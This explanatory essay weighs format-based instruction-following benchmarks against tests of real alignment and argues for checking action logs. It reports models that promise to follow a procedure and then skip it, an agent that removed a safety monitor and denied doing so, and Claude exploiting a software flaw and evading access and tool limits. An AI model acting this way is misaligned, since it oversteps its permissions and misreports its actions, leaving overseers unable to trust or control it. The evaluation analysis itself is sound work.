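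The document makes faithfulness to intent the foundation, but it does not let models guess freely at what that intent is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against two opposite mistakes. One is following instructions only literally, which fails in cases the user did not foresee. The other is privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which replaces that person's judgement with the model's. For example, if a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but the decision remains theirs. A format checker can detect when a model ignores the wording of an instruction, but it cannot detect either of these mistakes.

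Guo and Wolfe's test covers much more of the document. It has 596 short conversations, each with a note on what a compliant response would do. GPT-5 Thinking grades every response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as a pass. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The two-point gap between the last two could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 Thinking also graded its own responses, and may have scored them higher because they followed its own interpretation of the rules. The prompts were everyday text requests, and none tried to trick the model or required it to take actions. The test comes closer than IFEval to measuring alignment, but its grader may share the faults of the models it grades.

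### Promising to follow a procedure and then skipping it

Both kinds of test score what a model writes. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, looks at instructions about how to do a job, which a finished text may not reveal. In the main example, an auditor tells a model to open each file individually, without scripts or helper agents. The model agrees, then processes all fifty files in a single call. Shin subtracts the rate at which models actually follow the procedure, according to the log of their actions, from the rate at which they say they will:

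compliance gap = verbal compliance rate − actual compliance rate

Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions but bypassed it every time. None of the six models tested followed it in any of the 60 default sessions. With only ten sessions per model, a true compliance rate of up to about 26% could still produce ten failures, but zero in 60 across all six models leaves little doubt that they usually skipped the procedure.

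The models' compliance varied by procedure, at 97% for keeping an audit trail and 4% for masking private information. When Shin removed the tools that let the models delegate the work, compliance with the file-reading instruction rose from 0% to about 75%. This shows that the models could read the files one at a time, but not that they had become more obedient, since the experiment had removed the shortcut.

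Shin argues that the gap is inevitable when training rewards text without checking what the model did. This may explain these results well, but it does not apply to training that also checks the log. Shin also argues that no reader, human or machine, can detect the gap from text alone, based on the information theory theorem that processing a text cannot add information about its source. The theorem is true, but the text may already contain useful clues. If a model mentions an error that appears only in the thirty-seventh file, it has probably read that file.

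In Shin's study, nine people who saw only the written output identified none of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied, and their agreement with one another was only slightly better than chance. Evaluators should therefore check the log, which is usually available when a model acts through software tools. ProcBench also scores the steps of a procedure, but only those the model writes down.

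The models in this study are old by the standards of late 2026, but models still make false reports about their own actions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but no test of the agent's final text would have revealed it.

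### Working around a restriction

Some of the most worrying failures occur when an explicit limit blocks a model from completing its task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and that these cases were much less severe than security incidents it had reported earlier.

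A model could do any of these things and still have a perfect IFEval score. Format constraints rarely get in the way of a task, since a model can usually complete it just as well without commas. In Anthropic's cases, respecting the restriction could have meant leaving the task unfinished. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names two alignment problems behind the earlier security incidents: willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task and motivated reasoning, neither of which is a failure to understand an instruction.

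Testing for this requires a task that the model can finish only by crossing a stated limit. The evaluator would then check the log to see whether the model stopped, asked for permission or went ahead. Mowshowitz reports that the new Model Spec adds a rule against getting around a prohibition through delegation or indirect action.

### The case for keeping format tests

Format tests are still worth running if developers treat them as tests of a narrow skill. They require only a few hundred prompts and some short programs, and anyone can repeat the scoring and get the same result. They also don't need a model judge, which might miss failures that a developer needs to find, as GPT-4o did on ManyIFEval.

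These advantages matter for safety because many limits people set for AI agents are just as explicit. An agent may have to stay within a budget, leave certain files alone or ask before sending an email. A program can check all of these against a log of the agent's actions. If a model often breaks simple prohibitions that it understands and can follow, its developer has good reason not to rely on written limits alone.

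A pass is weaker evidence than a failure of this kind, and some failures are more worrying than others. A model that writes 13 sentences instead of 12 has probably miscounted, which is little evidence of whether it would delete a protected file. For safety, developers should focus on limits the model has shown it can meet, and keep some constraint types out of training so that the score still measures how well the model follows unfamiliar instructions. They should also score the quality of the answer separately, which would have exposed the flower-shop response.
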